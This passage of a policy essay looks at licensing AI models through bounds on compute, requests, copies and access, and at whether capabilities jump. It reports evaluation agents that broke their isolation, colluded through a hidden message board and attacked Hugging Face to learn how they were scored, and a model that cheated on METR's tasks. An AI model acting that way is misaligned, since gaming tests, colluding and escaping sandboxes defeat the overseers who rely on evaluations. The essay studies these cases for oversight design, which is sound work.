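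Hooker suggests examining a top percentile of the models released each year, ranked by an index of several measures instead of computation alone. The threshold would adjust automatically, and the number of examinations would stay manageable. But it has a serious flaw as a safety limit, because the harm that society can tolerate doesn't grow as the industry advances. If all models become more capable, so does the model just below the threshold, and the authority would exempt next year a model that it would have examined this year.

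### GPT-5 was probably smaller than GPT-4.5

Even at a given time, the largest training run may not produce the most capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ operations to continue that trend.

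Yet GPT-5 was the stronger model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 a year on that scale, so GPT-5, though smaller, was ahead by about a year's progress.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers train models. Most of the computation used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and skills, took about a hundredth as much. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason at length. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI was also short of time. Applying the new methods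 to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data than the company had.

If an authority had examined GPT-4.5 as the largest case and approved every smaller model on that basis, it would have approved GPT-5 without examining it. Premise 2, that the bound covers every lesser case, fails here because the cases are ranked by computation, but the harm depends on capability.

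The episode also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. In May 2024 they advised regulators to count only the computation used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more. They expected any change in the link between computation and risk to be gradual. Within months, post-training had become the main source of new capability, and a count limited to pre-training would have missed it.

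Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. Developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly without it becoming a large part of total computation, and Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. If the old pattern returns, size will again be a fair guide to which model is strongest, but the authority would still have no way of knowing in advance when the pattern will break.

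Including experiments, OpenAI probably spent more on research for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But a company's experiments contribute to many models at once, and there is no agreed way to divide them among those models.

### Computation at the time of use

As the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests showed, a model can do more when it may spend more computation on each task. Training thresholds leave this out entirely. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for how much it matters. If a user gives a model $m$ times the normal computation per task, the model performs like one trained with $C_{\text{eff}}$ operations, where

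$$\log_{10} C_{\text{eff}} = \log_{10} C_{\text{train}} + 0.7 \log_{10} m.$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation would then perform like one trained with nearly $10^{27}$. The first figure is well below both legal thresholds, and the second is above them.

Smaller increases are enough to cross one threshold. By the same rule, a model at $10^{25}$ matches one at $10^{26}$ when $m$ is about 27, though the studies behind the rule allow for any value between 10 and 100. An attacker could easily afford this, given how little the institute's largest tests cost.

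Performance can still plateau, although Ord notes that developers are quickly finding ways past this. The extra computation also helps most when answers are easy to check, so it helps a hacker, who can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, more than someone trying to persuade voters.

With a fixed number of chips, using 100 times as much computation on each task also means doing 1% as many tasks. A model that becomes dangerous only with the extra computation is therefore dangerous in fewer places at once.

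Ord considers counting computation at the time of use toward the threshold but sees a serious problem. The present rules try to identify dangerous models, whereas the new threshold would depend on how each person uses a model. This objection is strong for a model whose weights anyone can download but weaker for a hosted model under a licence, because the developer sees every request and can cap the computation used for each one.

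### Counting requests

For a hosted model, the developer can also enforce a cap on the number of requests. The authority then needs to know how many harmful results a given number of requests might produce.

Suppose that a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

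$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$, this gives the coding agent's earlier figure of up to 300,000 harmful results in a billion requests.

An authority can also use the rule to choose the cap. If it will tolerate $K$ harmful results, it can allow $N$ requests as long as $3N/n \le K$, which gives

$$N \le \frac{Kn}{3}.$$

With a tolerance of 10 harmful results, the agent's 10,000 tests justify about 33,000 requests. To justify a billion at once, the developer would need 300 million tests with no harmful results.

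Raising the cap in stages and counting harmless use as further testing reduces the testing needed before release. After the first 33,000 requests, the agent has about 43,000 clean results, which justify another 144,000 requests. If nothing goes wrong, it will have served more than a billion requests after eight stages. The developer has to notice every harmful result and restart the count whenever it changes the model. The calculation still works after a single failure, but the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

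The method suits harms that society can tolerate a few times, but not catastrophes. If the authority will accept only a 0.1% chance of one catastrophe in a billion requests, the formula requires three trillion tests without a failure, so the evidence has to come from something other than counting test results.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in a test may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Evaluators can measure it even when no test has produced a failure, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability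 that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

In a large deployment, most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The forecast estimates how high those will be:

1. Collect a few hundred or a thousand queries and measure each one's elicitation probability $p$.
2. Convert each into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the very small probabilities.
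3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries that a larger deployment will include.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape is a Gumbel distribution, which implies that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

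Suppose the riskiest query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has fallen by one third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third, to about 2.7, the riskiest query in 10,000 should work about once in 465 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. The 3/n rule treats every refusal alike, so it would have given a tester who saw 1,000 refusals no reason to expect this.

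Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. For a licence, that difference matters more than average accuracy, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

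They also gave a model various instructions about its role and tested whether it would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

These results cover deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. The coding agent would go from 10,000 tests to a billion requests, a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend further, but they haven't shown it, since checking would require generating the billions of queries that the method is meant to avoid. An authority that stayed within the tested range would require a million test queries, which is still a large number but 300 times smaller than the 300 million clean tests required under the earlier calculation.

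A forecast that is usually right within a factor of ten also needs a safety margin of at least tenfold. The forecast covers only behaviour that the testers thought to look for, because they have to say which answer counts as harmful before they can measure its probability.

A more basic problem is that the forecast is reliable only if the test queries resemble the ones users will send. The simulated attackers in the study did not adapt, whereas real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be riskier than anything in the sample. A developer could reduce this problem by repeating the forecast on live requests, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a way to monitor a model after release. The licence could require the developer to lower the cap when the forecast worsens.

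### When failures are not independent

Both methods assume that each request is a separate event, but in July 2026 many AI agents failed together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored them.

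If the agents had acted independently, a low failure rate could hardly have explained this. If each of 1,200 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, one or two would be expected to join, and the chance of ten or more joining would be less than one in a million.

Many of the agents had a common reason to misbehave, because their tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents also influenced one another. Those that found the message board learned about other agents' plans and adopted parts of them. Testing one agent in isolation could not have measured how likely it was to join an attack that hundreds of others were already carrying out.

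METR also found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. In the formula for harm, $h(c, s, e)$, capability and scale are separate quantities, and an authority might set a limit for each. But in this case, a larger scale increased capability. A limit on what one agent can do is a poor guide to what 1,000 can do if they can cooperate.

The investigation's numbers may be somewhat off, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, their data left out a small part of the activity, and they relied on AI agents that METR calls often unreliable to read the very long records. But no plausible correction would be large enough to suggest that the 700 attackers were a coincidence.

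Dependence also reduces the value of clean tests. Suppose the coding agent's 10,000 tests were really ten batches of 1,000 copies, and the copies in each batch would either all behave or all fail. The developer would then have only ten independent results. They could not rule out a failure rate as high as about 26% per batch, and a failed batch would mean 1,000 harmful results at once.

### Limits that a licence can enforce

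A licence can still make good use of limits on size, provided that the authority is clear about what each one limits.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | The developer's computing bill for that run | Capability, which rises as methods improve |
| Requests per year | The number of chances for a harmful result | How much harm each result does |
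| Computation per task | How much ability a user can add by paying for longer runs | Users who split a task among several accounts |
| Copies running at once | The number that can fail together | Cooperation with agents run by other companies |

For an open-weight model, the authority can enforce only the first of these, which is the least useful as a bound. Once people have the weights, nobody can count their requests or limit how many copies they run. Users can also fine-tune the model cheaply, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The authority can use a threshold on training to choose which open-weight models to examine before release, but it has to base its decision on what the examination finds.

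For a hosted model, the other three limits are enforceable because every request passes through the developer's computers. They work best together, since a cap of one billion requests does little to limit the worst case if each request may use unlimited computation. The authority could instead cap total computation. Suppose the coding agent may process 10 trillion tokens a year. That allows a billion small requests of 10,000 tokens each, or 200,000 very large ones of 50 million. The authority has to check both extremes before it accepts the total, because many small requests create more chances for blunders and very large ones give an attacker more power.

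A limit on the number of copies bounds the worst case only to the extent that the copies are isolated from each other. OpenAI also intended its agents to be isolated, so an authority should test the isolation. It should ask the developer to run as many copies together as the licence would allow, give some of them a reason to look for each other, and see whether they can make contact. If they can, the authority should treat them as a single system and assess the most they could do together.

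## Do AI capabilities grow in jumps?

When a licence covers a model and its later updates, $c_{\max}$ is partly a forecast. Such forecasts usually extend a trend, so they fail if capability suddenly gets far ahead of it. The average capability of the best models has risen fairly steadily, apart from a spurt in late 2024. Success at particular tasks, including hacking tasks, has risen much more abruptly.

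### Measuring a jump in years of progress

Calling progress sudden means little without an earlier trend to compare it with. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose that a record stood at $x_0$ at time $t_0$ and had been rising by $r$ a year, and that someone sets a new record of $x_1$ at time $t_1$. The size of the jump in years is

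$$J = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

For example, suppose a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the records.

AI Impacts applied this method to 38 trends in past technologies. It calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it. Twelve of the trends had at least one large and robust jump. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend, but the chance of one occurring in a given trend was only about 0.1% per year. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely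 to contain jumps.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) traces the large, robust jumps to ten events. One was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT.

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a data point from 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

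The size of a jump depends on which past trend the analyst extends. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships, the nearest available comparison, had been growing faster than exponentially, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years' progress. That threshold suits a history of ships and bridges, but a licence may run for only 12 months, and a capability that arrives a year early would make a forecast for that period wrong. For AI, it makes more sense to measure jumps in months.

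The question of whether AI progress is jumpy may be about whether average capability jumps, whether success at a particular task jumps, or whether anyone could have predicted the change. The history of flight shows how the answers can differ. Aeroplanes got faster gradually, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when planes could first fly the 1,600 miles without stopping and were about four times as fast as the best ships. The first intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957. Grace thinks that people could have predicted that one from how quickly rockets were improving, since a rocket with enough range to cross an ocean has to be extremely fast.

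Narrow measures also seem to jump more often than broad ones. In Grace's data, features of individual products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Many of those jumps came from unclear trends, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable.

### Emergent abilities and how testers score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Typically, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, then do much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and that making models larger still might produce more of them.

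In 2023, Schaeffer and co-authors replied that these abilities might only seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the sharp jumps show up on measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer, such as exact match. On smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of text, the same models improve steadily and predictably as they grow.

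This can happen, for example, when a model must get all 50 steps of a task right to succeed. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of success is $p^{50}$.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 49 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% |

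A tester who counts correct steps sees the model improve modestly, from 45 to 49.5. Counting completed tasks makes the same improvement look like a jump, from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on a pass-or-fail measure and smooth on a finer one. For licensing, it matters more which measure tracks the harm. Harm may also require every step to succeed. For example, an intruder who completes only 49 of the 50 steps needed to steal a company's data gets no data. In that case, the pass-or-fail score is the right one, and a smooth improvement in the model has an abrupt effect on the world. The jump is just as dangerous even if Schaeffer's explanation is correct,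 as it may be.

Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly. An intruder who gets halfway may still do damage, which makes harm rise more gradually. Attackers can also try again. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. If each attempt takes little time or money and nobody stops the attacker, serious harm becomes likely while the success rate per attempt still looks negligible.

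Retrying single steps has an even larger effect. If an agent notices every failed step and gets one more independent try at it, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to about 60%, even though no step has become easier. A model could therefore improve suddenly on many long tasks at once if it learns to check its own work or gets a better harness.

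AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported a measured case of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network with no defenders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would correspond to an accuracy per step of about 96.3% and 98.4%. Ten attempts per model are too few for precise estimates, but under these assumptions a difference of about two percentage points per step would double the success rate.

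Some jumps may have nothing to do with scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. A model with one layer too few can't learn the necessary sequence of operations, but adding that layer makes it possible. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It shows that a real threshold can exist, but one artificial problem is weak evidence of how often dangerous abilities depend on one.

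### Can anyone predict them?

Before an ability appears, small models all score about the same, so there is no trend to extend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this as the reason such abilities are hard to predict. In the 50-step task, for example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all of 100 attempts. A tester who saw only those failures could not tell it from a model that gets half the steps right.

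Measuring something that improves earlier would help. In the example, a tester who knew that accuracy per step had gone from 90% to 95% could have expected a large rise in completed tasks soon. Researchers have tried to predict success at tasks from a model's loss, or from the probability it gives to the correct answer, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge. Researchers are still looking for better intermediate measures. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) tries to relate loss more closely to particular capabilities, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) forecasts performance from substitute measures.

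For dangerous abilities, testers also have to choose what to measure. They would have to know which steps an attack requires and how those steps combine. A model might also find a route with 20 steps where the testers had assumed 50. At 95% accuracy per step, that would raise its chance of success from 7.7% to about 36%.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well the best models do after post-training, rather than forecasting a single model's score, and examines whether that boundary stays stable over time. This is closer to what an authority setting $c_{\max}$ needs, because the authority cares more about the best performance than the average. But the boundary is estimated from existing models, and as the paper notes, post-training can change performance greatly without more pre-training compute. GPT-5 beat a larger predecessor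 through post-training, and a new training method could push models past a boundary based on today's.

### Average capability since 2024

Models usually reach the top of any single benchmark within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set it so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

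Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. It later analyzed scores since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI found a steady rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such training.

The start of the new trend was a jump. The best score was 130 in June 2024 and 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1. Taking the earlier rate as 8 points a year, AI Impacts' formula gives

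$$J = \frac{142.7 - 130}{8} - 0.5 \approx 1.1 \text{ years}.$$

At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, the jump equals about 1.6 years of progress. It came in two steps about three months apart and is too large to be a measurement error. AI Impacts would not record it, but it would have thrown off any 12-month forecast made that June.

Progress has been much smoother since then. Eleven models set new records between o1 and June 2026, and by the same formula, with a rate of 14 points a year, none arrived more than two months early. The jump and the faster growth after it fit a pattern that Grace noticed in older technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, people should expect faster progress after a jump than before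 it.

By December 2026 the best score had reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model with the record. That is about 30 points above o1's score two years earlier, or about 15 points a year. The record was 162.5 in June, so progress over the last six months looks faster than the trend. Part of that recent gain may come from revisions to the index, since Claude Opus 4.5's score has moved from 150 to 152 although the model hasn't changed.

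The index tracks the overall pace well, but it would miss many of the jumps that matter for a licence. It is an average, so small changes elsewhere could hide a sudden gain in biology. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. The scores are also imprecise. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, is 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to more than five months of progress at the usual rate.

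### Particular tasks in 2026

A regulator who watches only a general index of AI capabilities can miss unusually fast progress in one area, such as hacking. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both" trends. But on Epoch AI's general index, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, almost the same as the record another OpenAI model had set in March.

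AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Grace's pattern slightly favours a faster trend, but two models are very little evidence. AISI checked whether its earlier estimate of the doubling time depends on a single model, and found that it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

Capabilities can also jump between versions of the same product. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the one it first tested. The newer version completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

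Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose even more steeply. ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark gives a best score of 0.50% at its release in March 2026. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same harness. The TNW article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, which Astra scored with a different harness.

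The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is almost the same as the one in the 50-step example, which came from raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99%. This is only an analogy, because the games are not chains of 50 independent steps. But ARC Prize says the games test four things together: exploring, working out how the game behaves, discovering the goal, and planning how to reach it. A model that is bad at any one of these may fail the whole game, so fixing a single weakness could raise its score a lot.

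Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also started near zero. A benchmark that nearly every model fails can hardly show gradual progress at first, and people pay most attention to benchmarks where scores rise suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence about how often capabilities jump, though it does show that they can.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026, made a leap on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark that left less room for further gains. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The best models from Google and Anthropic have made a similar leap, but many other models have not. ARC Prize's website lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for nine models or model families dated between 7 October and 17 November. Four scored above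 97%, and the other five scored below 6%. One of the low scorers, Inkling 2 Small, got 81.7% on the previous version of the benchmark and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Harnesses may explain part of the gap between the high and low scores, since Astra's 100% didn't come from the Standard harness.

New versions of a model can also improve much more on some tasks than on others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark where Fable 5.1 had scored 56.3%. On a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and Anthropic says the new model's skill extends to robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a benchmark of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's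 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Companies choose which results to publicise, so these figures may not be typical, but an authority that knew only the coding scores would not have predicted the robot result.

### Why the doubling times disagree

METR once estimated that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) has since estimated shorter doubling times, using a larger set of tasks. The table compares these with AISI's cyber estimates, which use an 80% success rate, and converts each doubling time $d$, in days, into a yearly growth factor of $2^{365/d}$.

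| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software, METR's older estimate | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software, since 2023, older tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Software, since 2023, newer tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Software, since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 17 times |
| Cyber, estimated in November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber, since late 2024, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

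A year after a model with a one-hour horizon, its successor would have a horizon of about three hours at the slowest of METR's rates and about 17 hours at the fastest. Much of this difference comes from the period each estimate covers. Progress sped up around 2024, so an estimate that starts later gives a shorter doubling time but relies on fewer models.

A new set of tasks can also make progress appear to speed up, or hide a real speed-up. When METR changed its tasks and testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, though the models had not changed. AISI fitted a trend to METR's data from late 2024 onwards, using its own 80% standard, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own figure for hacking. This agreement is some evidence that the recent pace is real.

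Researchers also disagree about how long this pace can last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update, put the growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computation on reinforcement learning and could no longer expand it so quickly. Epoch AI's index shows no sign of a slowdown by December 2026, though the predicted one could still come in 2027.

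METR's time horizons can't settle whether AI capabilities grow in jumps, because the best models are now too capable for the tests to measure reliably. METR got no robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the model cheated so often. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some new models late or not at all, so a jump could go unrecorded for months.

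AISI has only six cyber tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. A model twice as capable as Mythos Preview and one ten times as capable would get the same perfect score on these six tasks. AISI is building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defenders.

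## Can a bounding rule work if capability jumps?

Under a bounding rule, an authority has to name the largest foreseeable capability in advance, but a jump is a gain that the earlier trend did not predict. Critics can turn this into an objection to the whole approach:

1. The bound $c_{\max}$ rests on foresight.
2. A jump is a gain that nobody foresaw.
3. After a jump, the system may exceed $c_{\max}$, so the authority's check no longer shows that harm will stay within $H$.
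4. Unforeseen gains are the most dangerous ones, because nobody has prepared for them. The bound therefore fails when the public most needs it.

Step 1 is true of forecasts but not of every bound. An 80-tonne tank can hold no more than 80 tonnes whatever anyone predicts, and a developer can enforce a cap on requests without a forecast. Step 3 depends on where the bound is. A jump takes capability above the trend, but the authority may have set the bound well above the trend too. Step 4 is often right because defenders prepare for the attacks they expect, but a jump in the ability to solve puzzle games may harm nobody. The objection shows that a bound can fail, and how likely that is depends on what the licence covers.

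The objection that capability can jump is strongest when a licence covers a class of models, or a model and its later updates. The ceiling $c_{\max}$ is then a forecast, and a new training method could break the trend it is based on. The jump may also produce an ability for which the authority set no ceiling.

The objection is weaker against a licence for one fixed model, which can improve only through new prompts, tools, harnesses or retraining by users. Such gains can be large. A bigger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon for hacking about sevenfold, and two changes to a harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games. But testers can try known methods like these before the authority decides, so only techniques that they overlooked or that nobody has invented yet can surprise them.

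### How long does a safety margin last?

The simplest reply to the objection is to leave room for surprises. Suppose that a model's measured capability is $c_0$ and the unacceptable level is $m$ times as high. If capability grows smoothly and doubles every $D$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$c(t) = c_0 \times 2^{t/D},$$

and it reaches the unacceptable level when

$$t = D \times \log_2 m.$$

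With a doubling time of four months, a margin of four lasts eight months. Doubling the margin to eight adds only four months, which makes it just long enough for a 12-month licence. At the fastest of METR's rates, a doubling every 89 days, the same licence needs a margin of about 17.

Now suppose that capability also jumps by a factor $J$ at some point. To last for a licence of $T$ months, the margin must satisfy

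$$m \ge J \times 2^{T/D}.$$

If capability doubles every four months and can also jump fourfold, a one-year licence needs a margin of 32. If the authority had allowed only for smooth growth and set the margin at eight, a fourfold jump on the first day would mean the margin lasted four months instead of twelve. A jump of eightfold or more would use up the whole margin at once.

Nobody knows how large $J$ should be. The jump in late 2024 equalled about 1.1 years of progress at the earlier rate. Time horizons for software tasks were then doubling about every seven months, so 1.1 years of progress would multiply them by about 3.7. This is only a rough guide, because the jump appeared in an index of many benchmarks and not in time horizons. No practical margin would cover a jump as large as the one to the first nuclear weapons, which were more than 2,000 times as effective, weight for weight,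 as the best earlier explosives.

A wide margin can also keep safe versions from customers, and the same formula gives the length of the delay. If an authority demands a margin of 32 and capability doubles every four months, it will start refusing new versions 20 months before smooth growth would make them dangerous. If no jump comes, customers lose 20 months of safe use.

A margin also needs a scale on which "four times as capable" has a clear meaning. Time horizons provide one, at least for tasks that people can time. A biology test doesn't, because four times a score of 40% is more than a perfect score. An authority can still require a low score on such a test, but it can't work out how long the resulting gap will last.

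### Castle Bravo

Even in physics, a stated upper limit can turn out far too low. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about dangerous experiments, reports that the explosion also trapped scientists in their bunkers and affected ships outside the calculated danger zone.

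Whether a safety margin is large enough depends on the estimate it multiplies, and accounts of the predicted yield differ. The historian Alex Wellerstein gives a predicted maximum of 6 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15, or 2.5 times as much. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons, and 15 is slightly less than twice the top of that range. A danger zone calculated for double the maximum would therefore have been too small if the maximum was 6 megatons and just large enough if it was 8.

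For decades, the usual explanation was that the designers had wrongly treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb's fuel, as inert. Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that this is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos, where they work, show that reactions in lithium-7 added little to the explosion. Colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own computer codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in how those calculations described materials under extreme conditions, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

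An AI authority should be wary of narrowing its margin because a developer says it now understands the last surprise. After a surprise, people naturally look for the missing factor and add it to their model. If Bates and Chadwick are right, experts wrongly believed for 70 years that they had found that factor.

Nobody could stop the bomb's explosion halfway, but a developer can restrict a hosted AI model, watch what it does and switch it off.

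### Limiting what the system can reach

An authority could give up on predicting what the system will be able to do and limit what it can touch instead. Let $V$ be the most harm that anyone could do through the permissions, networks and accounts that the licence allows. If those limits hold, then

$$h(c, s, e) \le V \quad \text{for every capability } c,$$

and a jump no longer matters. This would be the closest thing in AI to the largest tank at a chemical plant.

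A bounding rule might work for the invented coding agent. Suppose the agent has 2,000 customers, and each lets it change one website but not the site's backups. If losing a site until it is restored from backup costs at most $50,000, the worst case, in which every copy of the agent fails on the same day, is a loss of $100 million. An authority that tolerates losses of $100 million a year could approve the agent without knowing how capable it is.

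The difficulty is that a more capable system may get past the limits. If the probability of this is $q(c)$ and the loss outside the limits could be as high as $L$, then

$$\text{expected harm} \le V + q(c) \times L,$$

and capability is back in the formula. The reply works only if $q(c)$ stays small as capability grows, and that depends on the kind of limit.

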